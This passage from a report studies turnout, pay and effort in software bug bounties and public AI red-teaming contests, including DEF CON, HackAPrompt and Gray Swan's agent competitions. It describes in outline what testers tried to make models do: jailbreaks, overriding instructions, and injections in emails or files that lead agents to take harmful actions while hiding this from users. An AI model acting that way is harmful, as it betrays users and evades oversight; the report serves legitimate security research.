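If researchers move to newer programmes, existing ones should receive fewer reports when new ones launch. Maillart and colleagues tested this with 1,212 monthly observations, adjusting for each company's popularity and average bounty. In their simplest model, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to an existing programme that month. They also found weak evidence that existing programmes lost more reports when the new ones paid better.

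The results suggested that launches reduced reports more at newer programmes, contrary to the study's prediction that older programmes would suffer most because their easy bugs should already be gone. In the model that also adjusted for fixed differences between programmes, each launch reduced reports to a brand-new programme by about 1.2, and the loss shrank by about 0.08 for every month of the programme's age. By that estimate, a programme about 16 months old would lose no reports. One possible reason is that the researchers most likely to switch have already left an older programme, and those who remain are loyal to it or know its software well.

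Sridhar and Ng dispute the evidence for switching because cause and effect could run in both directions. Companies might start bounties because existing programmes are receiving many reports. This alone would make new launches look less harmful to existing programmes than they are, so it could not make reports seem to be lost when they were not. But if companies tend to join just after a boom in reports, the normal end of the boom could look like an effect of their arrival.

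To reduce this problem, Sridhar and Ng used the number of data breaches reported in the United States over the previous nine months. News of breaches may persuade companies to start bounties but should have little direct effect on how many bugs researchers report to existing programmes. Sridhar and Ng therefore looked only at the changes in programme launches that they could predict from breaches. In their main estimate, each new programme was associated with 0.15 fewer reports a month to an existing one, with a margin of error of about 0.3 either way.

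This result is consistent with a small loss, but not one as large as 1.2 reports. However, the two studies covered different kinds of programme. Those in Sridhar and Ng's data had all started as invitation-only, and the researchers point out that such programmes may have a more stable group of contributors. Ng also worked for HackerOne, which has a commercial interest in showing that new customers do not harm existing ones.

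Many researchers stay with a few programmes, even if some switch often. *Diversity or Concentration?* found that most hackers on HackerOne concentrated on fewer than five programmes, where they earned most of their bounties. Hata and colleagues found that only a third of contributors had earned bounties in more than one programme. Among the most active contributors, most moved between many programmes, but a smaller group worked mainly on the browsers Chromium and Firefox.

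The two groups also seem to look for different bugs. Among the seven active contributors who answered a survey by Hata and colleagues, those who moved between programmes spent at most half a day on a typical bug, while most of the browser specialists spent between a day and a week. Seven people are too few to establish a pattern, but their answers suggest that a programme could replace departing contributors with newcomers and still lose the people willing to spend a week on one flaw.

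### Comparing programmes that pay different amounts

Zhao, Grossklags and Liu found that programmes whose expected bounty was $100 higher received about three more reports, after adjusting for popularity and the overall activity of hackers. Yet the one-third of HackerOne programmes that paid nothing received a fifth of all contributions. Unpaid reports can still bring hackers private benefits. Walshe and Simpson note that a good reputation on the platform can earn a hacker invitations to private programmes. They also found almost no relationship between a programme's average bounty and its total number of reports.

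Economists use elasticity to measure how strongly people respond to pay. It is the percentage change in what people supply divided by the percentage change in the reward. If a 10 per cent increase in bounties brings 2 per cent more reports, the elasticity is 0.2. Sridhar and Ng estimated an elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2 for the typical HackerOne programme. By their estimate, a programme that receives four valid reports a month would get about half a report more each month if it doubled its bounties.

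Comparing programmes can easily give a wrong estimate of the effect of pay, because companies choose their own rewards. A company may raise its bounties because it is receiving few reports, which would make high pay look ineffective. Another may pay well and also answer reports quickly, so that the effect of its quick answers would be mistaken for an effect of pay.

Sridhar and Ng had no reliable data on how serious each bug was or how much software each programme covered, and they think their estimate is probably too low. Their statistical model, which included pay, age, industry, revenue and popularity, explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in monthly reports. Adjusting for each programme's fixed characteristics raised this to 39 per cent, so programmes differ in lasting ways that matter a great deal but that the researchers couldn't identify.

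HackerOne's managers told Sridhar and Ng that inexperienced hackers respond least to pay and the best hackers respond more. An average elasticity could hide this difference, since most participants are not among the best. To test this, researchers need data from a programme that changed its rewards, with separate counts for routine and valuable bugs.

### Google's reward increase

In July 2024, Google raised the maximum reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010 but left rewards for its least sensitive applications unchanged. The programme's rewards had changed little since 2013. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), who all worked at Google, analysed the effects in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*. Their data from 2023 and 2024 covered 957 distinct bugs from 487 researchers, including bugs in Google's cloud services, which received their own programme in October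 2024.

The average rose from 35.4 bugs a month before the change to 48.3 afterwards, an increase of 37 per cent. Wang and colleagues also looked at two Google programmes whose posted rewards had not changed, one for abuse of Google's products and one for open-source software. Their combined total rose from 14.9 bugs a month to 16.5. This smaller rise makes a general surge in bug hunting a less likely explanation, although the two programmes covered different software and shared few researchers with the main one.

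A simple average can also mislead if monthly bug counts were already rising before July 2024. Wang and colleagues therefore used regression discontinuity. They fitted one line to the monthly counts before the change and another to the counts after it, then measured the gap between the lines at July 2024. A steady upward trend would make both lines slope upward without creating a gap, so a sudden jump is better evidence that the new rewards made a difference.

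The estimated jump was 10 bugs a month, but its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a drop of 8 to a rise of 28. The study therefore doesn't establish that higher rewards increased the total number of bugs. The method may miss an effect that builds slowly, since researchers can take months to hear about a reward and find a difficult bug.

When Wang and colleagues excluded all cloud bugs, the overall increase disappeared. Cloud bugs had made up about 40 per cent of the programme before the split, so publicity for the new cloud programme might explain much of the increase. However, a large grant in December drew some of the best researchers away from the main programme, which could have hidden a real increase in the remaining bugs.

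### More valuable bugs

The evidence is stronger for the most valuable bugs. Reports that Google's reviewers labeled "high merit" for their exceptional quality rose from 1.50 to 4.67 a month. Bugs in the most sensitive systems, which Google calls Tier 0, rose by 3 a month from a very low level. Both increases remained after Wang and colleagues excluded cloud bugs.

| Type of bug | Change in bugs per month | Elasticity | 95 per cent confidence interval |
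|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4 to 48.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 to 15.3 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| High merit | 1.50 to 4.67 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Tier 0 | Up by 3.0 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The average payment for all bugs rose by 177 per cent and the number of bugs rose by 37 per cent, which gives an elasticity of 0.21. This is close to Sridhar and Ng's estimate for HackerOne, even though the two studies used very different methods. Payments for high-merit bugs rose by 157 per cent and the number of these bugs rose by 211 per cent.

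The intervals for valuable bugs are wide because researchers found few of them. High-merit bugs may have increased far more than payments did, or only about a third as much. The elasticity for Tier 0 appears to be above 1, but the estimate of 7.24 is too uncertain to use to plan a budget.

Another weakness of the elasticities is that Wang and colleagues calculated them from the average amount Google paid per bug, which depends on the kinds of bug people reported as well as the posted rewards. In the two comparison programmes, the average payment rose by 76 per cent although Google had not substantially changed the posted rewards. An organiser therefore can't assume that raising its own posted rewards by a given percentage would produce the response the elasticities predict.

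The discontinuity method showed the clearest jump in Tier 0, about 2.3 bugs a month, which chance alone would be unlikely to produce. The evidence of a jump in high-merit bugs was weaker. Google rearranged its reward categories when it raised the rewards, and its own reviewers assigned the labels. Part of the increase in valuable bugs could therefore come from changes in how reviewers classified reports.

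### Who found the extra bugs

The number of people submitting their first report each month stayed about the same after Google raised its rewards. A few of those who joined after the change were much more productive in their first six months than earlier newcomers. None of them had transferred from another Google programme. They may have been more skilled, or may have worked harder because the rewards were higher.

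Researchers who had taken part before July also contributed to the increase in valuable bugs. They accounted for a larger share of all Tier 0 and high-merit bugs than in earlier periods. This conflicts with Maillart and colleagues' advice to favour recruitment over retention. Experienced researchers had apparently not run out of bugs they could find, and some may have avoided the hardest searches because the old rewards did not justify the time.

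Some of the additional work on valuable bugs probably replaced other work. The share of bugs in Google's ordinary (Tier 2) applications fell from roughly 29 to 14 per cent. The small share of low-severity bugs more than doubled, so the change did not improve every report.

Wang and colleagues explain these patterns by dividing researchers into professionals and incidental researchers. Professionals treat bug hunting as a major source of income, so they may choose harder targets or switch programmes for higher rewards. Incidental researchers report bugs they come across while using a product or pursuing a hobby. They need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but a higher maximum reward has little effect on how many bugs they notice. Wang and colleagues did not ask researchers about their income or motives, so this division is a plausible interpretation of the results rather than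 something they measured.

The effect on valuable bugs may have been temporary. Total bugs continued to rise in 2025, but Tier 0 and high-merit bugs seemed to taper off later that year. Researchers may have found the easiest ones in the months after Google raised its rewards, much as they do after a new programme launches. The number of newcomers also grew in 2025. By then, AI tools had made bug hunting easier and other companies had raised their own rewards, so Wang and colleagues could not separate the lasting effect of Google's decision from the effects of these changes.

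### What higher rewards buy

The Google results and the low elasticities for total reports suggest that extra pay mainly brings in more skilled work and changes where people search. It seems less effective at bringing in more people. An AI company that wants skilled testers to attempt difficult attacks on agents might therefore do well to raise the reward for those attacks specifically. A higher maximum reward would be less promising for recruiting hundreds of occasional testers who speak different languages, because the number of newcomers at Google did not rise in the six months after it raised its rewards.

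These results come from raising rewards that were already substantial, so they don't show what would happen if an unpaid programme began to pay or a company cut its rewards. Google is also unusually well known, and a smaller organisation might need to spend more on publicity before skilled researchers noticed a change in its rewards.

A company may also draw researchers away from other companies. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the productive newcomers had previously worked on other companies' bounties. If a researcher stops testing another company's software to earn more from Google, the total amount of testing may not increase. Society benefits from the move only if the researcher works harder than before or finds more important bugs at Google than they would have found elsewhere. The same problem could arise if AI companies compete for a small pool of capable red teamers.

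### Hours spent finding nothing

None of these studies measured the total time researchers spent searching. Suppose a company doubles its bounty and 100 people each respond by working 20 extra hours, but the software has so few flaws left that nobody finds another. The elasticity of reports is zero, even though the higher reward led to 2,000 more hours of testing. Without a record of those hours, the company might wrongly conclude that researchers do not care about money.

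Report counts can also stay level while effort falls. If a new automated tool halves the time needed to find a bug, researchers could cut their hours by half and still submit as many reports as before. A count of reports would then show no participation decay.

Because the records don't show how many hours hackers work, it is also hard to judge whether bounty hunting is worthwhile for them. In *Supporting Data-driven Software Development Life-cycles with Bug Bounty Programmes*, Walshe modelled how hackers' activity on bounty platforms changes over time and concluded that participation is "infeasible, even on a short-term basis" for significant numbers of them. For these hackers, leaving may be a sensible response to low earnings, and reminders or a friendlier community would do little to change that.

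More bug reports do not necessarily mean more security. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) point out that a company's own staff might have found some of the reported bugs before an attacker could use them. If staff would have found 40 of 50 reported bugs in time, the bounty protected the company from at most 10. To estimate this benefit, a company would have to compare the bugs outsiders report with those its own staff find independently.

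AI companies can measure testers' effort better than many software companies can. Security researchers can often study a program on their own computers, so the developer sees nothing until they submit a report. Testers of a commercial AI model usually send their prompts to the company's servers, so the company could count failed attempts as well as successful ones. It would still miss the time testers spend planning an attack or practising on models they run themselves.

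## Turnout and effort at public AI red-teaming events

Organisers of AI red-teaming events usually run every attack through their own website, so they have a record of failed attempts, which most organisations running bug bounties lack. Their figures are much better evidence of turnout and effort than of how long people keep participating, because most events last only days or weeks and organisers rarely publish when each person started and stopped.

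### Three years at DEF CON

The first public red-teaming event for generative AI opened at DEF CON in August 2023 with about 2,500 people in the queue, according to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tried to make language models misbehave in fifty-minute sessions, as CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reported. They held 17,469 conversations with the models, an average of 7.8 each. (The slides give an average of 3.82, which does not match their own totals.) Participants submitted 6,384 conversations as successes, and the organisers accepted 2,702 (42 per cent).

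Participants chose very unevenly among the 21 challenges. They held 2,350 conversations trying to extract a hidden credit card number, but 191 trying to show that a model treated majority and minority groups inconsistently. The five most popular challenges accounted for 44 per cent of all conversations, and the one about languages other than English accounted for 2 per cent. Doubling the number of participants would not have changed these proportions if the new ones had the same preferences.

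In 2024, the organisers replaced the line-up of models with a single one, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, and asked for written reports instead of quick successes. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *To Err is AI* that the judges required each report to show a systematic failure, not just one alarming answer. In two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports and earned $7,400 from a $10,000 prize pool, so the size of the pool did not limit the number of rewards.

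The drop from 2,244 participants in 2023 to 495 in 2024 may not reflect fading interest, because the 2024 event had less publicity and demanded more work, and either change could have reduced turnout. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* points out that the 2023 event grew out of a high-profile partnership with the White House and set tasks that almost anyone could try. It also reports that over 30,000 people attended DEF CON in 2024, so the conference was not short of potential participants.

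The organisers also changed the rules during the 2024 event. They sent most reports back at the first stage of review, usually because the report showed only one example of a known weakness. To give people a sense of progress, the judges added a $50 bounty for interesting single examples, alongside a $500 bounty for systematic failures. They received so many single jailbreaks that they stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day.

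One participant, a security engineer, was frustrated by the early rejections and again when the judges withdrew the $50 bounty for jailbreaks. He kept going and earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. This included two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work, and the remaining $350 equals seven $50 bounties. McGregor and colleagues believe he would not have persisted without the early $50 payments and the later move to a higher standard.

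This is the organisers' opinion about one person, with nobody to compare him to. Still, it suggests that small payments don't always reduce effort the way they did in Gneezy and Rustichini's experiments. The engineer could treat $50 as a sign that he was getting closer to $500, while the students had no larger reward to work towards.

Making it easier to take part also helped. The organisers had intended a simple web page as a warm-up before participants submitted reports through code, but most of the reports the judges accepted relied on the web page because it took much less effort to use.

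AI Village, which runs the events, changed the task again in 2025. In *Generative Red Team 3*, it writes that the first two events were good at getting more people involved but produced findings in formats that developers found hard to use at scale. The 2024 event uncovered unknown flaws, which the 2023 event had not, but it also revealed that the evaluations behind a model's documentation could be faulty.

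AI Village therefore offered bounties in 2025 for finding errors and gaps in evaluations, which are sets of test inputs with code that checks the model's answers. The announcement came before the event, so it gives no turnout figures. Even complete figures could not show whether people were losing interest in any one task, because they would compare three different tasks.

### From signing up to taking part

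Many people who sign up for these events never do any testing that the organisers count. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day contest that HackerOne ran in September 2025 with Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 (43 per cent) solved at least one of the eleven challenges, and 72 solved them all. The paper counts only those 217 as "active", so someone who tried for hours without solving a challenge is counted as inactive.

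Half of the active participants solved a challenge within about 19 minutes of opening their first one. But 68 active participants did not solve one until more than a day after the contest began, mostly because they started late. A count of active participants after one day would have missed almost a third of them.

The last challenge was much harder than the others. All 124 participants who solved at least ten challenges opened it, and 73 of them solved it. Of the 93 who solved fewer, 47 never opened it, and only one of the other 46 solved it. People who struggled earlier were therefore less likely to try the hardest challenge, perhaps because they felt discouraged or ran out of time.

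Choosing participants carefully does not guarantee that they will take part. In 2024, Anthropic recruited testers to attack a new pair of classifiers that block dangerous requests to its model Claude and dangerous answers from it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 800 people applied and the company invited 405, based on their available time, experience and ethical judgement. The researchers estimate that 183 of those invited, or 45 per cent, became active.

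Anthropic's share is close to the 43 per cent in the HackerOne contest, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic counted people as active if they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times, even if they never succeeded at anything. Under the HackerOne contest's definition, Anthropic's share would probably have been much lower, because its task was far harder.

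Testers could earn up to $15,000 per report for finding a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten prohibited questions. They submitted 113 reports. The researchers excluded 17 as not applicable, 9 for attacking the wrong subject area and 2 because the tester had sent an improved version, which left 85 for analysis. None of the reports contained detailed enough answers to all ten questions, but Anthropic also rewarded partial success and paid out $95,000 in total.

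Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people enrolled in the 2024 NIST pilot but do not say how many were active. If 43 to 45 per cent were active, about 200 people did the testing. The number could easily be higher, because the tasks needed no technical background. They included getting a meal planner to give harmful advice and a film guide to reveal spoilers.

### Estimating hours of work

Anthropic's bounty is unusual because the researchers also estimated how many hours people spent on it. They divided time into equal intervals and counted a tester as working throughout any interval in which the tester sent at least one query. With 30-minute intervals, for example, a tester who sent queries at 10:05, 10:20 and 14:10 would be counted as working for one hour, because the first two queries are in the same interval.

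The result depends on the interval's length. To choose it, Sharma and colleagues surveyed testers during the programme and used 69 answers about hours worked. They picked the length that brought the total hours from the logs closest to the total those testers reported. They then repeated the calculation on random resamples of the answers to see how much the estimate varied, and widened the range after checking predictions against held-back answers.

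The average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent interval of 3,241 to 7,417. That is about 26 hours for each active tester, with a plausible range of 18 to 41. The researchers warn that people may overstate their hours, which would make the estimate too high. Survey respondents may also have worked differently from non-respondents.

Dividing the $95,000 by these hours gives average pay of about $20 an hour, or between $13 and $29 across the interval, including testers who earned nothing. Organisers can still usefully compare this average with pay for other work a skilled tester could do, but they can't make that comparison from reports and payouts alone.

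### Effort during a competition

Scored entries alone can be a misleading measure of effort. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which over 2,800 people tried to override the instructions of three language models. Participants tried about 560,000 prompts on a practice page, where 7.7 per cent succeeded. They also entered 41,596 prompts for scoring, and 83 per cent of those succeeded. An organiser who kept only the scored entries would have missed 93 per cent of the prompts and greatly overestimated how often the attacks worked.

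Submissions declined slowly during HackAPrompt, although participants solved nine of the ten challenges within the first few days and nobody solved the tenth. Participants had a reason to continue because the scoring rewarded shorter prompts. Prompts got shorter towards the deadline, which Schulhoff and colleagues attribute to participants optimising their entries. Much of the later effort therefore probably went into refining attacks that already worked rather than finding new ones.

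The prize rules also influenced which models people attacked. GPT-3 was the default on the practice page but received only 10 per cent of the prompts. ChatGPT, for which successes scored double, received 49 per cent. Flan, a smaller model with its own $2,000 prize, received 41 per cent. Some participants said Flan was easier to fool, so the prize may not explain all of its popularity.

Rewards had less influence on the tenth challenge, even though it had the highest difficulty score. It allowed only emojis as input, and Schulhoff and colleagues think people became frustrated because gradual progress was so hard. The $50 bounties at DEF CON addressed the same problem by rewarding partial progress.

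In the HackerOne contest, successes rose fastest in the first 48 hours and then levelled off. This may not show participation decay, because the number of possible successes was limited. The 217 active participants could have recorded at most 2,387 successes across the eleven challenges, and they recorded 1,772, or 74 per cent of that maximum. The 72 people who solved every challenge had no reason to continue. To measure decay, Bozdemir and colleagues would have needed to report how many of the people with unsolved challenges were still trying each day.

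### Gray Swan's agent challenge

The largest of these events by number of attempts was a challenge that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. In 44 simulated scenarios, participants tried to make AI agents break their own rules, for example by leaking private data or taking forbidden actions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and that over 62,000 attempts succeeded. On average, each person made about 900 attempts and succeeded 31 times.

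The organisers released new scenarios in four weekly waves. This gave people a reason to return, but no published figures show how many took part in more than one wave. They also offered prizes for total successes, for speed, for being the first to break a particular model in a particular scenario, and for a beginner's first success.

Only 161 people won any of the $171,800 in prize money, according to Gray Swan (2025). That is about 8 per cent of participants. The ten highest-ranked people received about $53,700, or 31 per cent of the prize money. They also had 8,955 successes, at least 14 per cent of the total of 62,000. Their true share may be larger, because the ranking counted only "unique" successes and the total may include repeats.

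The top five all finished with 924 successes, and speed decided their order. There were 44 scenarios and 21 models, which makes 924 combinations, so they had probably broken every one that counted. After that, further attempts could not improve their rank. A leaderboard with a maximum score can therefore remove one reason for the most capable testers to continue, even if they could still find new weaknesses.

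Participants made the most attempts on the models that were hardest to break. The two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest success rates, about 1.5 and 1.6 per cent, and received 110,089 and 118,905 attempts. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the easiest to break, received 57,382. If a leaderboard rewards each combination of model and scenario only once, people who have broken the easy models can gain only by working on the hard ones. This could correct the tendency of ordinary bounties to draw everyone towards easy flaws.

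### The indirect prompt injection competition

Gray Swan's later competition was smaller and accepted only prompt injections placed in material such as emails or files. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action without revealing the attack in its reply to the user. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts, with $40,000 in prizes (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). After seeing how the agent responded, participants submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and 8,648 succeeded.

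Each participant saw the 13 models under different false names and in a different order, which prevented people from all starting with the same model or choosing a famous one. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 of the 464 participants, about a third or less, and the average participant tried roughly four models.

This time, the hardest model did not receive the most attempts. Claude Opus 4.5, with a success rate of 0.5 per cent, received about 12,000 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a rate of 8.5 per cent, received about 19,600. Organisers therefore cannot assume that participants will persist with difficult models as they did in the first challenge.

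For every model, successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so there was no general sign that easy weaknesses were running out. More testing would probably have produced more successful attacks.

The success rate could stay steady even if participants found few new weaknesses. The organisers removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario but kept slightly altered versions, and participants could reuse a successful attack on another model or scenario. A second wave of scenarios also gave them new targets. Dziemian and colleagues think the sharper rises for some models may have come from participants finding an effective attack and reusing it.

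The comparison also doesn't account for when people made their attempts. A model's successes can rise in line with its attempts whether people make a thousand attempts a day throughout or most of them in the first week. The result is evidence that easy attacks didn't run out, but it doesn't show whether participants stayed active.

### Prize money and turnout

The table lists these events. A dash means the organisers reported no figure. The amount in brackets is the prize money divided by the number of active participants.

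| Event | Invited or enrolled | Active | Attempts | Valid findings | Prize money | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | – | 2,244 | 17,469 conversations | 2,702 accepted | $13,500 in hardware ($6) | 2½ days |
| HackAPrompt 2023 | – | Over 2,800 | About 600,000 prompts | 34,641 successful entries | $37,500 ($13) | – |
| DEF CON 2024 | – | 495 | 200 reports | – | $7,400 paid ($15) | 2 days |
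| NIST pilot 2024 | 457 | – | – | – | – | Within September–October |
| Anthropic 2024 | 405 | 183 | About 4,720 hours | 85 reports used, none universal | $95,000 paid ($519) | – |
| Gray Swan agent challenge 2025 | – | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | $171,800 ($86) | 30 days |
| HackerOne and Hack The Box 2025 | 504 | 217 | 2,116 challenge launches | 1,772 solved | – | 10 days |
| Gray Swan indirect prompt injection | – | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | $40,000 ($86) | 3 weeks |

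The first Gray Swan competition had 4.3 times as much prize money as the second and attracted about 4.3 times as many people, so both offered about $86 per participant. This does not necessarily mean that turnout rises in proportion to prize money, or that an organiser can attract another participant by adding $86 to the prizes.

Two events are too few to establish such a rule. The first competition was longer, accepted more kinds of attack and offered a prize for beginners, so it might have attracted more people even with the same prize money. The organisers may also have raised more money because they expected a larger crowd. The match may also be a coincidence. In the Tullock contest described earlier, with identical contestants and a fixed cost of entry, a prize 4.3 times as large would attract only about twice as many people.

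The other events don't fit the rule well. HackAPrompt had slightly less prize money than the second Gray Swan competition but about six times as many participants. The 2023 event at DEF CON offered three graphics cards worth $4,500 each as prizes and attracted over 2,200 people. Curiosity, publicity and an easy start can evidently attract many people without much prize money, at least for a short time.

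Gray Swan's new competition, launched in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, could be another test of the rule. At $86 in prize money per participant, it would attract about 3,500 people. A very different turnout would be evidence against the rule, but a similar one wouldn't show that the money caused it.

The two competitions also can't show that participation is declining. Turnout fell by 77 per cent from the first to the second, but so did the prize money, and the task became more specialised. Average effort did not fall in the same way. Participants each made about 30 attempts a day in the first competition. In the second, they each made about 28 a day if we average over all three weeks, or 42 if almost all the attempts came in the two main weeks.

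The lower turnout could mean that the pool of red teamers is shrinking, as Gray Swan's chief executive described, or that the pool stayed the same and fewer people found a smaller, harder competition worthwhile. Gray Swan could distinguish between these explanations by inviting the same people to a series of competitions with equal prizes and keeping some models and scenarios unchanged. Dziemian and colleagues hope to run a competition every quarter but plan to use new scenarios and the latest models each time, which would make a decline in participation hard to identify.

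Counts of valid findings are even harder to compare. A success at HackAPrompt could be one prompt that made a model print a set phrase, while a DEF CON report in 2024 needed evidence of a systematic failure. Instructions can also affect the results. Feffer and colleagues gave an AI attacker 45 versions of instructions adapted from five real exercises and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Instructions that described the harm very broadly or very precisely led to more successes than those in between. Instructions that included examples were associated with more successes, and those that explicitly defined the harm were associated with fewer.

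Human testers may respond to instructions differently from an AI attacker, and they can ask questions. At DEF CON in 2024, the judges effectively ran a help desk and gave participants individual feedback. An online competition with the same written rules could have produced fewer good reports just because participants lacked this help.

### How a few people do most of the work

In the indirect prompt injection competition, the 50 most active participants, 11 per cent of the total, made about 88 per cent of all attempts. That works out to an average of about 4,800 attempts each, about 60 times the average of 80 or so for everyone else. On Zooniverse, the top tenth of volunteers contributed about 34 times as much on average as the rest.

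Effort may therefore be concentrated among even fewer people in AI red teaming than in image sorting, though this evidence comes from only one competition. The prizes probably increased the inequality, because people with a realistic chance of winning had a strong reason to continue. A short session reduces it. At DEF CON in 2023, nobody could spend weeks on the task, and the three winners together made only 2 per cent of the accepted submissions.

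The top 50 also accounted for about 88 per cent of the successes. If they were largely the same 50 people who made the most attempts, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else and found more mainly because they tried more, much like the top Zooniverse volunteers. But they may also have chosen harder targets, in which case they were more skilled than their success rate suggests.

Average turnout figures are a poor guide to how many attempts an organiser could lose. If five typical members of the top 50 had stayed away, the competition would have lost about as many attempts as if 300 of the other 414 participants had. Turnout would have fallen from 464 to 459 in the first case and to 164 in the second.

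Some discoveries depended on even fewer people. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of successful attacks that worked across several scenarios and models with only small changes. Four of the groups each came from a different person working alone. The largest contained 63 attacks, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Nine people contributed to the fifth group.

No one can know whether someone else would have found the same attacks if these four people had not taken part. The researchers grouped attacks by how similar their texts were, so another participant could have used the same idea in different words without appearing in the group. Still, an organiser who lost only these four of the 464 participants might have missed the attacks that applied most widely.

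### Attacks that work on more than one model

An attack that works on several models makes one tester's effort more valuable, but it also gives developers more opportunity to free ride on each other. To measure how well attacks transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all 13 models in the competition and two others. They left out attacks that a given model could not process, such as image tasks for a text-only model.

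Attacks transferred much better from strong models to weak ones than the other way round. The 44 attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time against each of the other models. None of the attacks that broke Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded against Opus 4.5. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a similar pattern from the first competition. It also reports that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

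The developer of a weaker model can therefore learn a great deal from tests of a stronger one. The developer of the strongest model gains much less from waiting for others to test theirs, because attacks that work on weaker models rarely work on its own. Free riding between rival developers is thus one-sided. This also means a hundred people testing a strong model may reveal more about the whole industry than a hundred testing a weak one, even if they report far fewer successes.

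The way Gray Swan distributed the results limited free riding. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Only the British and American government institutes received the full set. The public received 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model, so a company that did not take part could learn little about its own product from them. Several developers and the British institute also sponsored the competition, which spread the cost.

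Governments have their own reasons to take part. NIST, whose AI centre helped analyse the data, considers such competitions a better way to measure how well defences would withstand real attackers. A government institute that sees every developer's results can also warn one company about a weakness testers found in another company's model.

In the repeated tests, many attacks failed against the same model they had originally broken. The competition judged most attacks only once, so some of the 8,648 successes were partly due to luck. Participants could also adapt an attack from one model to the next, which may have made attacks seem to transfer more than if people had developed them separately.

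### Whether people come back

None of these organisers has published the share of participants who returned for a later event. Figures from a single competition can show that 50 people did most of the work, but not whether the same 50 will do so next time. An organiser with permanent accounts could measure the return rate by counting how many active participants in one event made at least one attempt in the next.

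The clearest example of an organiser bringing testers back is an October 2024 exercise that drew its team from the NIST pilot's 30 highest scorers. The team spent three days testing office software from four developers. Kennedy and colleagues report that its members came from a broad range of backgrounds and disciplines. Because the organisers considered only the top 30, the exercise can't show how many of the 457 would have returned if everyone had been welcome.

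Selecting the highest scorers could also narrow what gets tested. Someone may score poorly overall but be the only participant who knows how a model fails in a particular profession. Organizers could test retention more fairly by inviting a random group of former participants as well as the highest scorers, then comparing how many in each group accepted and what they found.

Participants in Security Arena, an event held in March and April 2026, submitted automated systems instead of attacking the model by hand. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) counts 21 attacking systems and 20 defending ones, plus one of each from the organisers. The organisers can run each submitted system thousands of times without its creator's help, but they still need people to return if they want attacks based on new ideas.

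## Bounties run by AI companies

AI companies publish little of the data that could show whether testers keep returning to a standing bounty. They do publish most of their bounty rules, which determine much of what a tester can gain or lose by continuing.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies' safety practices, compared seven developers and listed only Anthropic as offering a bounty for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI now offers one too. The table covers the main programmes that take reports about AI behaviour, using the latest terms and figures available in late 2026. A dash means the organiser has announced no figure.

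| Programme | Who may take part | Jailbreaks | Maximum reward | Published counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Anyone who signs up through the bounty platform | Excluded | $7,500 | Six rewards by June 2026 |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal ones, biology only | $50,000 | – |
| Anthropic's jailbreak bounty | Accepted applicants and invited testers | Universal ones, biology only | $35,000 | – |
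| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak channel | Anyone | Accepted for one model | Unpaid | – |
| Google's AI programme | Anyone | Excluded | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Over $430,000 paid by October 2025 |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Adults with no ties to Mozilla or the model's developer | Accepted for many companies' models | $15,000 | Submissions by the top five contributors |

### What each programme covers

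OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty mostly covers agents. Besides prompt injection, it accepts leaks of proprietary information, ways to bypass account restrictions, and cases in which an agent performs a forbidden action at scale on OpenAI's own website. OpenAI considers other flaws if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix. SecurityWeek, a news site, reports a maximum reward of $7,500.

OpenAI's biology bounty pays far more for a much narrower task. In July 2026, the company doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 and said it might pay smaller sums for partial success. It promised to tell its researchers about later changes in scope, so outsiders can't tell from the announcement which models the bounty covers today.

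Testers have to choose the right one of several channels at Anthropic. The public security bounty covers infrastructure and code. In its May 2026 policy for that bounty, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks and asks people to report them by email instead. A separate, private bounty for universal jailbreaks grew out of a short campaign with rewards of up to $25,000, and the campaign's participants then moved into a continuing programme, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). The maximum reward is now $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

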